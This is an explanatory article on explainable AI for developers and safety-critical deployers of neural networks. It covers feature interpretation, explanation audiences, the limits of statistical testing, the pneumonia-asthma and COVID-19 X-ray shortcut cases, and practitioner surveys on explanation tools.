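# What developers and safety-critical deployers of neural networks need explained, and how much transparency they require

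## What does it mean to explain a neural network, and who asks for it?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a set of sensor readings, into an output, such as a label or a steering command, by doing arithmetic with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets those numbers by adjusting them example by example until the outputs are close to the right ones. Engineers now put neural networks into vehicles, aircraft, hospital equipment and industrial plant, and the people who build, approve and depend on these systems often want to know why a network produced a particular output. The field that tries to explain this is called explainable AI, or XAI. Its central difficulty comes from how a network stores what it has learned, which can be shown with a very small network.

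### Inside a small image classifier

3Blue1Brown's lesson *But what is a Neural Network?* builds a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. The first layer holds each pixel's brightness as a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The last layer holds ten numbers, one for each digit, and the largest is the network's answer. Two "hidden" layers of 16 units each lie in between. Each unit is a *neuron*, and the number it holds is its *activation*.

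A neuron in a hidden layer takes the activations of all the neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each by a number of its own, a *weight*, and adds up the results. It then adds one more number, the *bias*, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. For a neuron in the first hidden layer:

a = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₇₈₄a₇₈₄ + b)

Here a₁ to a₇₈₄ are the pixel brightnesses, the w's are the weights, b is the bias, and σ is the squeezing function, which sends very negative totals close to 0 and very positive ones close to 1. A bright pixel raises the neuron's activation if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. A person could therefore build a detector for a short horizontal stroke by hand, with positive weights along the stroke and negative weights just above and below it. The network has 12,960 weights and 42 biases, 13,002 numbers in all.

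The training procedure sets all the network's parameters without instructions about what a 7 looks like. The hope in the lesson is that the first hidden layer will learn to detect small edges and the second will combine them into loops and long lines. 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* examines the trained network to check. The network classifies about 96% of new images correctly, but its first set of weights, drawn as pictures, looks "almost random", with loose blobs instead of edges. It also confidently classifies an image of pure noise as a 5, partly because every training image showed a clean digit in the middle of the frame and nothing in the procedure rewarded uncertainty.

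A conventional program for the same job would contain lines such as "if there is a closed loop above a straight stroke, answer 9". When it failed, a reader could look for the faulty line. The trained network has no such lines. A person could read all 13,002 of its numbers and calculate by hand that the noise image produces a 5, but would still not know why the answer was 5 and not 3.

The same holds when a company publishes its code and weights. Publication makes a system open, in that outsiders can run, test and change it. The code sets out the layers and the training procedure, and the weights are the numbers that training produced. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." They use "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models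 can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. Open weights give researchers something to study that a customer who sees only the outputs lacks, but researchers still have to do the studying.

### Two meanings of "feature"

Much of that study is a search for "features", a word with two easily confused meanings. An *input feature* is a measurable part of what goes into the network, such as a pixel, a sensor reading, or a patient's age. An *internal feature* is a pattern that the network has learned to represent in one neuron or across many.

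*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron that responds to cars in InceptionV1, an image classifier far larger than the digit network. The researchers followed the weights backwards and found that this neuron becomes active when earlier neurons detect windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. The pixels are input features here, while "wheel", "window" and "car" are internal features. In the next layer, however, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that respond mainly to dogs. Another neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have nothing obvious in common. Olah and colleagues suspect that this sharing saves space, and it does little harm as long as dogs and cars seldom appear in the same picture. But it makes the network much harder to interpret, because a single connection between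 two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations.

A trained network contains no written rule, but it may contain a rule that someone could recover. Researchers disagree about how often this is possible. After thousands of hours of looking at individual neurons, Olah and colleagues believe that the typical neuron, or combination of neurons, is understandable. They also report that many researchers are deeply sceptical and suspect that an apparent "dog detector" is really responding to fur-like texture or some other pattern that tends to accompany dogs. The best evidence that neurons are understandable comes from those that detect curves. The researchers worked out how these neurons function, set new weights by hand based on that understanding, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. Passing such a demanding test is strong evidence, though a curve is much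 simpler than a pedestrian.

### What counts as an explanation

An *explanation* here means information about why a model gave an output, made for a particular person and purpose. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) treats an explanation as the answer to a question, which makes it easier to see how explanations differ. For a network that detects pedestrians in images from a car's camera, "Why did it mark this lamp post as a person?" calls for a *local* explanation, which covers a single output. "How does it decide what to mark as a person?" calls for a *global* explanation, which covers the behaviour of the whole model. *Counterfactual* explanations answer questions about cases that did not occur, such as "Would it have detected the cyclist if her coat had been lighter?" or "How much rain could blur the image before it missed her?" A safety engineer may well find these more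 useful than an account of what did happen.

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between an "explanation", the information a system provides, and an "interpretation", the understanding a person gains from it. An engineer may learn from a coloured map of important pixels that the detector depends on shadows, while a passenger may learn nothing from the same map.

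There are two broad ways to get an explanation. One is to build an *interpretable model*, whose decision rule a person can read and follow, such as a decision tree with a handful of branches. The other is to train whatever network works best and then compute a *post hoc explanation*, for instance by scoring the pixels that contributed most to an output, or by fitting a small decision tree that imitates the network. That tree is a second model, and Liao and colleagues warn that such an approximation may not cover every instance, so a person could read the tree correctly and still be wrong about the network.

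*Transparency*, the wider term, means giving people the information they need about a system, including its data, limits, test results and any explanations. Writers define these terms differently. Tomsett and colleagues confine transparency to a system's internal workings and training data, while Liao and colleagues put data and performance under "explainability". *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), which deals with autonomous systems in places such as nuclear sites, finds no easily reusable, detailed definition of what makes such a system explainable, or of where explainability overlaps with transparency. It advises first establishing who will receive the explanation and what the system will be doing at the time.

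### One pedestrian detector, six people asking

*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) describes explainability as "a requirement rather than a convenience" for perception in automated driving. Suppose a car with a pedestrian detector hits a man crossing at dusk under a large umbrella. At least six parties have an interest in how the detector works, some of them long before the accident, and each would ask a different question.

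| Who asks | Connection with the detector | A question they might put |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds, trains or adapts the network | Which kinds of image does it get wrong, and are they missing from the training data? |
| Deployer | Runs the vehicles and answers for their use | On which roads, and in what weather, can we rely on it? |
| Operator | Sits in the car and supervises it | Has it detected the person ahead, or must I brake? |
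| Certifier | Confirms independently that it meets set requirements | What evidence shows that it finds people of every size within the conditions claimed for it? |
| Accident investigator | Reconstructs the failure | Why did it not mark this man in the seconds before the impact? |
| Affected person | Was in the road | Why did the car not stop for me, and can I challenge the maker's account? |

Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a University of York programme on assuring autonomous systems, assigns global explanations mainly to developers, who need to predict where a model will misbehave and correct it. Developers also want local explanations for odd cases, while end users and accident investigators mostly need local ones. This is a sensible first division, but it doesn't account for how much time each person has. The operator has perhaps a second, so an explanation that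 takes ten seconds to read is useless to her even if it is correct. The division also overlooks the possibility that some questions can be answered without looking inside the network. Test results broken down by road type and weather would answer much of the deployer's question.

Whether the investigator gets an answer depends on choices someone made well before the accident. Tomsett and colleagues point out that anyone examining past decisions needs a system that either stored its outputs and explanations or can reproduce the explanations exactly as they would have been at the time. If the manufacturer has since retrained the detector, reproducing them requires the old version, and keeping old versions could be expensive for models that update continuously.

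These people also differ in what they want disclosed. In one of Tomsett and colleagues' cases, a loan applicant who understands a credit model well may be able to game it, so the lender has a reason to keep it obscure. A pedestrian has little to gain from gaming a detector, but the system's owner may still limit what outsiders see to protect its intellectual property, and the injured man's lawyer may want that same material. Tomsett and colleagues also count people whose personal data was used in training among those involved. For a detector trained on street footage, these could include passers-by who don't know their image was used.

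### Sorting people by what they know and want

Job titles are a poor guide to what each person can understand, though they are a convenient way to list who asks for explanations. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that a label such as "consumer" of a model covers both a doctor and a patient, who need quite different explanations. Scales from "novice" to "expert" are no better, because they measure schooling but not experience. The paper's framework describes a person's knowledge separately from the person's needs.

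Knowledge can be *formal*, *instrumental* or *personal*. Formal knowledge is textbook theory, instrumental knowledge is skill with tools and methods, and personal knowledge comes from experience and from the values of a person's communities. Each kind can concern machine learning, the domain the data come from, or the *milieu*, meaning the physical and social surroundings in which people use the system. A safety driver with no training in machine learning may have years of personal knowledge of the roads. She may know that children step out from behind parked vans at one school crossing, which the developer cannot learn from the network's weights.

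The needs have three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it, which Suresh and colleagues admit are hard to define precisely. Below them are seven objectives:

- to debug or improve the model
- to check that it complies with standards or regulations
- to decide how its output should affect what one does next
- to justify an action that the output influenced
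- to find out how one's own data are used
- to learn about the subject that the model deals with
- to contest a decision

Five tasks serve these objectives: judging whether a single prediction is reliable, detecting mistaken or discriminatory behaviour, finding out what information the model uses, finding out how much each factor matters, and learning the model's strengths and limits. One task can serve several objectives. For example, judging whether the detector's output at the crossing is reliable helps the driver decide whether to brake and, months later, helps the injured man contest the company's account.

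The framework is useful in practice because it doesn't tie any need to one profession. A safety driver, for example, may be the first to notice a fault and the best placed to describe it, even though debugging seems like the developer's job. The researchers tried the framework on 58 papers about interpretability systems or their users and could describe the people and needs in all of them. Twenty-three of the papers described people with practical machine-learning knowledge, but only two mentioned personal knowledge of machine learning, the tricks and intuitions that come with experience. Describing all 58 papers shows that the framework's vocabulary is broad enough, but not whether a designer who uses it will produce explanations that help anybody.

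### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust appears in almost every list of goals of this kind, and it is the goal most likely to mislead. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) separates trust from trustworthiness. *Trust* is an attitude of the user, who believes that the model will perform a particular task and accepts the risk that it may not. *Trustworthiness* is the model's ability to perform that task. Either can exist without the other. The task also needs to be stated, since a detector might be trustworthy for finding adults in daylight but not for finding children at dusk.

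Trust is *warranted* when the model's trustworthiness causes it. If the safety driver relies on the detector because its display draws crisp boxes around people, her trust is unwarranted even if the detector is good. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing this by measuring her trust, making the detector worse or better, and measuring again. If her trust stays the same, it did not depend on the detector's performance. They cite a medical case in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy, and an explanation can have the same effect because it is also part of an interface.

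Safety-critical deployers should therefore want explanations that produce *calibrated trust*, meaning that people rely on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Simply increasing trust is a bad target, because calibrating trust sometimes means lowering it. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a model that is right only half the time, no better than a coin flip. If an explanation shows that the model is mostly right on one recognisable kind of case and mostly wrong on another, users know when to rely on it, even though its accuracy has not changed.

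Warranted trust can come from two sources. A person may follow the model's actual reasoning and find that it agrees with good reasoning in the field. This requires some prior idea of what good reasoning there looks like, so a layperson cannot judge even a simple, fully readable decision tree on a specialist subject. Or a person may rely on the model's record, as patients rely on a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues describe this second kind as essentially trust in the evaluation. It is only as good as the match between the test cases and the cases the model will later face, so a detector's results on dry summer roads may be a poor guide to how it will perform on a wet November evening.

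## Why is testing not enough in safety-critical work?

Safety-critical systems have to fail far more rarely than any affordable test can show. With ordinary software, engineers make up the difference by reading the program and reasoning about it, but nobody can read a trained network that way. A network can also score well on its tests for reasons that won't hold in use. If all of this is true, developers need some other kind of evidence, and an explanation of how the network works is one candidate. The need for tests that resemble real use isn't enough to justify looking inside a network, because every product has that need.

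### How engineers come to trust ordinary software

Suppose a hand-written braking controller must apply full braking within 100 milliseconds if an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance. Engineers trace this requirement to a part of the design, then to particular lines of code, then to tests. A reviewer can also work backwards from the code and be suspicious of any line that serves no requirement.

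*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels et al., 2024) describes what companies must do under standards such as IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems in general, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for cars. A company must identify situations that could injure someone and assess the risk of each. For components that break at random, it calculates a probability of failure and compares it with a permitted maximum. Software doesn't wear out, so its faults are all design mistakes. Design mistakes don't occur at random, and for the most dangerous situations the standards require additional methods for avoiding them.

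Tests are one of those methods, but even thousands of them cover only a fraction of the possible speeds, distances and road surfaces. Two assumptions let testers conclude more from them. The *uniformity hypothesis* is that a program that handles one input correctly will also handle similar inputs correctly. The tester can see that the controller compares the distance with a threshold, so every distance below the threshold takes the same path through the code, and a few tests can represent them all. The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that the programmer has written something close to a correct program, so the likely faults are small slips, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to". Testers can plant such slips and count how many their tests catch.

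Both assumptions are sometimes false for ordinary software too, but an engineer who doubts that two inputs take the same path can read the code to check.

### Why the same reasoning fails for a trained network

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) reports the work of engineers and researchers from companies such as Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF. It points out that data replace instructions in a learned component, so engineers can no longer trace a requirement to the code that meets it. If a car maker requires its pedestrian detector to find children at dusk, its engineers can trace that requirement to the training data but not to particular weights. A reviewer can check whether the data include enough children at dusk, but cannot tell which part of the network will respond to them.

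This removes the usual grounds for the uniformity hypothesis. A typical image classifier performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single test image runs practically all of its code without showing which other images the network will treat alike. The weights determine the boundaries between kinds of cases, and these may not be where a person would put them. For example, two photographs of the same man, with and without an umbrella, may fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

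The competent programmer hypothesis, which assumes that programs are written nearly correct, is even harder to justify for neural networks because nobody wrote the weights. Delseny and colleagues list three errors that come from learning itself: the chosen type of model may contain no good match for the task, the training data are only a sample of the possible inputs, and training may settle on a solution that is not the best available. All three can occur even when the developers make no mistakes. Training favours whatever reduces the error on the examples, so a network that does this through an irrelevant pattern may be very far from the program its developers wanted.

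### How much a clean test run proves

Suppose a network goes through n independent trials without a failure. If its true probability of failure in each trial is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, its failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, because ln(0.05) is about −3. A pedestrian detector that finds all 30,000 people in a test therefore has a failure rate of at most about 1 in 10,000, with the same confidence. If a fleet of cars passes a million pedestrians a day, that bound still allows about a hundred misses daily.

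Aviation has a far stricter target, usually less than one failure per billion flight hours for failures that could destroy an aircraft. Setting 3/n equal to one in a billion gives n = 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 342 years. A single failure during that time would raise the bound to about 4.7/n and the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

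These figures overstate what testing can show, because they are calculated as if the trials were independent and the test conditions matched those in service. Thirty frames from one second of video, for example, are not independent trials. Strictly, developers also have to restart the count whenever they retrain the network, because the new weights may fail where the old ones did not.

The target, however, applies to the aircraft function, not necessarily to the network alone. A designer can add a conventional fallback and require less reliability from the network, provided the two are unlikely to fail together. Nobody could test ordinary flight software for three billion hours either, so much of the confidence in it has to come from tracing and reading the code. That confidence is missing for a network that nobody can trace or read.

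### The pneumonia model and the asthma patients

More testing does not help if the test data have the same fault as the training data. In the best-known example, a project in the mid-1990s trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted factors. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

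*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project team nevertheless decided against using the networks. The team had also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules, and one of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used the pattern to keep patients with asthma out of hospital would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

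A conventional test set could not reveal this. Its asthma patients had received the same intensive care, so the rule also predicted their outcomes correctly. A model that had learned how dangerous pneumonia is for untreated asthma patients would have scored worse.

The researchers saw the rule in the readable system and inferred that the networks contained it too. Caruana and colleagues write that the networks had "certainly" learned it, while Caruana (2017), in slides for a later talk, writes "probably". The team knew several ways to repair that fault, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also picked up the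 asthma pattern, but a person could correct it by changing one weight.

Caruana and colleagues then returned to one of the project's datasets with a newer kind of interpretable model. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% had died, with 46 features for each. The model adds up separate contributions:

risk score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + a few terms for pairs of features

Here β₀ is a baseline, each x is one feature, such as age or temperature, and each f is a curve that a doctor can look at and redraw. On 4,352 patients kept back for testing, the model had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so the readable model came close. It showed the asthma pattern again, and it also gave lower risk scores to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which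 researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these two patterns too, and recommend investigating them.

### X-ray classifiers that read the labels

A model of this kind suits a table of 46 measurements but would be little use for an X-ray, where a single pixel means nothing on its own. Most work on medical images uses neural networks. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that these groups had taken their COVID-19 images from one source and the other images from a different one. Any difference between the sources, such as in scanner, cropping or lettering, therefore also distinguished the COVID-19 images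 from the others. A network could use such a difference as a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with that answer.

They did not audit the published networks themselves. They trained their own in the same manner and, because chance in training can produce different networks from the same recipe, eventually examined hundreds of them, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. As the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, reports, the study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It used two datasets:

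| | Images with COVID-19 | Images without |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408, from figures in scientific papers and from websites | 112,120, from one hospital in the United States |
| Dataset II | 1,596, from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia |

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on two datasets. Dataset I imitated the data behind the published networks, and Dataset II was meant to be fairer because all its images came from one region. They tested each network on unused images from its own dataset and then on the other dataset. With one training set, the average AUC fell from 0.992 on familiar sources to 0.76 on unfamiliar ones, and with the other it fell from 0.995 to 0.70. Guessing scores 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over chance, or more. Training on Dataset II did not prevent the drop. Simpler models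 did no better, and the gap remained when the researchers counted as positive only those Valencia images in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which score each pixel by its influence on the output, to find out what the networks relied on. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows drawn on the image, and the image's edges and corners. They also used a separate network trained to make COVID-19-negative images look positive and positive ones look negative. It altered the lungs in ways that radiologists would recognise, but it frequently altered the letters too.

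The researchers then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. On the negative image, the network's odds for COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to roughly even, although the lungs had not changed. They also tried 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only about four raised the odds more. This is strong evidence because it doesn't depend on interpreting a coloured map. It also shows that the uniformity hypothesis can fail in a trained network, since most people would call two X-rays with the same lungs and different lettering "similar inputs".

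Still, a better test set, with images from other hospitals, revealed the problem before anyone had explained the networks. DeGrave and colleagues argue that such a test can miss shortcuts that exist in both the original and the new hospitals. They found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, about as well in unfamiliar hospitals as in familiar ones. If men made up more of the COVID-19 patients than of the other patients in both datasets, a network could score better on both by detecting sex. Even the reduced scores of 0.70 and 0.76 may therefore overstate how well the networks detected the disease itself. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the performance. That estimate is less certain than the result of the marker experiment, because showing that a shortcut is available does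 not measure how much a network uses it.

### The case for validating instead

Medicine offers good reasons to doubt that doctors should always understand a treatment before using it. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Acting on persuasive explanations has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved them wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because those people were developing more cancer, and dying more often, than the control group.

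Critics of compulsory explanation argue that careful measurement of whether a treatment or model works is what protects patients. If an opaque network detects more tumours than a readable model, choosing the readable one means missing more tumours. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, review how current methods can fail and mislead decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation, on both the developers' own data and data from elsewhere, as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations, and they warn against making explainability a condition of clinical use. They make this recommendation "in the absence of suitable explainability methods", so they object to relying on today's tools, and their objection would weaken if the tools improved.

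The critics also argue that the model in the asthma case correctly predicted what its data recorded, which was death under the usual care. The mistake was using it to judge who would be safe without that care. Caruana (2022) accepts much of this in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, saying that the original model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The critics recommend stating which decisions the data can support, validating the model for those, and forbidding its use for any others.

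They are right about where the mistake came from, but it is unclear how their remedy would have helped anyone find its effects in time. A thoughtful doctor could have warned that treatment had influenced every patient's outcome, but that warning applies equally to all 46 features. The readable model showed which features had effects in the wrong direction. It would help less with a condition that still raises the risk, but by less than it would without treatment. The curve for that condition would slope in the expected direction, so a doctor might see nothing wrong.

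Validating the pneumonia model for its intended use would have required a trial in which it helped decide which patients went home. Such a trial might well have exposed the asthma problem, but through the deaths of asthma patients. The project had roughly this trial in mind, but the team would not start it with a network they could not inspect. Drug developers face a similar problem, so they test compounds on animals before giving them to people, although animals are an unreliable guide. Similarly, an explanation would not establish that a network is safe, but it might let developers reject a dangerous one before a trial.

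The comparison with medicine is also weaker when the tolerable failure rate is lower. A trial with a few thousand patients can show that a drug works better than the alternative, because many patients do badly on either. But an aircraft maker who relied on testing without understanding how a flight control function works, as doctors did with aspirin, would need three billion hours of testing to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

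Explanations don't supply the missing failure rate, though. An engineer may be reassured to learn that a detector responds to heads and legs and not to shadows, but can't calculate from that how often it will fail. Testing leaves a gap, but it doesn't follow that explanations fill it. The 15 specialists whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed expected more from explanations in development than in certification.

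### Which failures could only an explanation reveal?

Some shortcuts exist in one source of data and not in others, like the side markers on the X-rays. A better test set exposes these, and an explanation is mainly useful for showing developers what to fix. They may be able to find the fault without a trained diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 study, used specially trained networks to check whether positive and negative images in a dataset differed in sharpness or contrast. The two groups differed in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but not in three collections compiled by medical professionals. The method is an easy way to check for those two shortcuts, but it can only look for what somebody has already thought of.

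Other shortcuts, perhaps including a link with patients' sex, are present wherever developers can get data, so more data of the same kind won't reveal them. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* similarly notes that additional data does not necessarily help with shortcuts, whereas less biased data can. A tester who suspects the link with sex can break it by balancing the sexes in the test set, or by editing the images as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. The test can then settle whether the model relies on the link. An explanation can lead a tester to suspect a shortcut, although researchers still dispute how often explanation tools point to shortcuts that nobody had in mind.

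No acceptable test set could have revealed the failure in the asthma case. Exposing it would have required data on asthma patients with pneumonia whom doctors had left without intensive care, and Caruana and colleagues note that changing patients' care to collect such data is usually unethical. The same problem arises wherever people already respond to a danger and so change the outcomes recorded in the data. If a plant's operators always shut down a pump when it starts to vibrate, the records may suggest that vibration seldom leads to an accident.

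Testing also cannot cover all the very rare combinations of circumstances, because that would take too many tests. An explanation helps with these cases only if it describes something general about the network. If engineers knew that a detector could recognize people only when their legs were visible, they could predict that it would miss someone standing behind a low wall, without needing a photograph of that situation. They could not learn this from a map of the important pixels in a single image.

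In all of these cases, the reader has to recognise the fault. The asthma rule alarmed doctors because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A false pattern that agreed with medical opinion would not have alarmed them, and they might have approved it for the same reason that surgeons approved of radical mastectomy.

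## What do developers say they want, and what do they use?

The researchers who analyzed the COVID-19 networks had time to train hundreds of them. Developers in companies have less time and answer to more people. Several groups have asked these developers what they hope to get from explanations and which tools they use. The samples are small, from 14 to about 50 people, and few of those people build anything that could injure someone. Even so, the groups all found that developers hope to explain their models to many kinds of people but mostly explain them to themselves and their colleagues.

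### Engineers as their own audience

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). The researchers believed theirs was the first study of how organisations use explanations in deployed systems. Their findings describe the field at the end of the 2010s.

About twenty of the fifty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not use explanation tools. They described four needs. The most common was debugging, which meant finding out why a model did badly on certain inputs and which input features they could drop. One data scientist had 60 features and suspected that five would work equally well. The second need was monitoring, because the data a deployed model receives drifts away from its training data. Teams could measure how far each feature had drifted, but not how much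 the model relied on it. The third was transparency, which meant having reasons to give customers who complained or asked about an underwriting decision. The fourth was audit, because financial firms have to review every model internally before using it. The data scientists wanted to show the reviewers that a model was sound, for example that a tiny change in an input would not make the output jump.

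This list probably overstates the demand somewhat. Fiddler Labs, which sells monitoring and explanation software, led these interviews. The interviewers asked data scientists whether explainability would help with the problems they had just described, and few were likely to say no.

The other thirty or so people, at about twenty organisations, described what they had deployed. The most popular technique was *attribution*, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed to an output. Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples of explanations in use, six of which are attributions. Machine-learning engineers read the explanations in five of the examples, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators read them in the other three. None of the listed readers were borrowers or policyholders. No interviewee had deployed a global explanation, the kind that Ward's guidance assigns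 mainly to developers, although some were studying them.

One company in the study came close to safety-critical work. It detected facial expressions in video of people driving, and its engineers used heat maps, like the saliency maps of the X-rays. The maps revealed a fault in a network for detecting raised cheeks, which was relying on the mouth because people who smile usually raise their cheeks too. But the engineers could only look at one video at a time, and they had 100 million frames. Averaging the maps didn't help, since a pixel that shows a mouth in one frame may show a window in the next. To detect drowsiness, they instead trained a separate network for each sign, such as closed eyes or yawning, and combined the outputs in a simple model, so that a person could see which signs had led to the conclusion.

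Organisations gave several reasons for not showing explanations to the people affected. An insurer wanted to tell drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and mostly returned outliers. Other organisations worried that explanations would leak private training data. Many found that the explanations disagreed with their own experts, whose judgement they treated as the standard.

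Judging explanations by expert intuition can go wrong, because when an explanation looks odd, the expert cannot tell whether the model or the explanation tool is at fault. One company that works with lenders compared two popular attribution tools. *LIME* makes many small changes to an input and fits a simple model to the results. *Shapley values* apply a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players, with the input features as the players and the prediction as the gain. The company preferred Shapley values because LIME's explanations did not match human intuition. This may well have been the right choice, since other researchers had traced some of LIME's instability to its random sampling. But a developer who picks a tool because it agrees with intuition is then less able to use it to find where intuition is wrong.

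But agreement matters inside a company. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020), which draws on 22 interviews with people in industry, describes interpretability as work that people in different roles do together. They compare their ideas of how a model behaves, often to build trust in one another as well as in the model. An attribution chart may persuade a risk department to approve a model even if engineers learn little from it.

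### What practitioners think explanations cost

A later interview study included more people who work on vehicles. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. The researchers found eight of the 14 through their own contacts and the rest through referrals.

Habiba and colleagues asked 14 practitioners to define explainability, and the definitions varied with the job. Some defined it as a way to make a system transparent enough for people to accept. Others wanted to know how a system had reached a decision, or which features and data mattered so that they could improve the model. Only one, an architect at a supplier for autonomous driving, defined it in terms of safety, and he was thinking of bias against people. Five of the 14 worked on cars or autonomous driving.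 The researchers also list how each person explains a model, and they record "no standard practices" for all five, though one of the five mentioned Shapley values elsewhere in the interview.

Another of the five, an AI safety expert, said that developers should consider explainability at every stage from requirements to testing. He was less hopeful about explaining a network's inner workings to end users, who he thought would find them overwhelming. He suggested giving users understandable measures of robustness and performance. The critics in medicine who prefer validation hold a similar position.

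Ten of the 14 said they had trouble explaining models to people without technical training, and seven complained that there was no standard way to do it. They also described what explanations cost them:

| What explanations may cost | Practitioners who mentioned it (of 14) |
|---|---|
| Security and privacy | 9 |
| Accuracy | 7 |
| Speed, computing power and development effort | 6 |

Part of the security concern is that people could use detailed explanations to game a model. One data scientist worried that fraudsters would use them to get past a system that checks car-insurance claims.

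The effect on accuracy is less clear. "Better explainability leads to poor results," said a data scientist in the car industry. That can be true when developers replace a network with a simpler, readable model, but not when they add a post hoc explanation, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged and takes only computing time and effort. How much accuracy a readable model loses also depends on the task, and Caruana's pneumonia model lost little or none. The interviews record what practitioners believe about this trade-off but do not measure it.

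### Convenient tools, few checks

The most recent survey is quantitative but small. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, asked people with direct experience of explanation methods to describe a recent project, and 43 replied. The main results cover the 34 who had used post hoc methods. The other nine had used only interpretable models, so most questions about choosing and checking a post hoc method did not apply to them.

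The 34 respondents could choose several answers. Twenty (58.8%) wanted to understand patterns in their data, and the same number wanted to enhance trust. Eighteen (52.9%) wanted to debug or improve a model, and only three (8.8%) mentioned complying with regulations. The option about trust was worded as "enhancing" it, so the results cannot show whether anyone also hoped to make users trust a poor model less.

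Twenty-four respondents (70.6%) used attribution, and between them they named 16 different techniques. Asked why they had chosen a particular method, 18 (52.9%) said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 (47.1%) said it was popular, and 10 (29.4%) said rigorous research supported it. Choosing a well-documented tool is sensible if the alternatives are equally good, but few of these respondents could have known whether that was true.

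The checking of explanations was haphazard too. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked respondents how they had checked that their explanations were correct. Fifteen (44.1%) compared them with expert knowledge, 13 (38.2%) did sanity checks suited to their field, and 12 (35.3%) used a quantitative measure. Four (11.8%) ran a study with users. Eight (23.5%) did not check at all, and five of those assumed the explanations were correct because they looked as expected.

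The two most common difficulties were not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation and struggling to understand the results or explain them to end users, each of which affected 15 people (44.1%). Thirteen (38.2%) had trouble fitting the method into their existing work, and nine (26.5%) did not know how to set its parameters.

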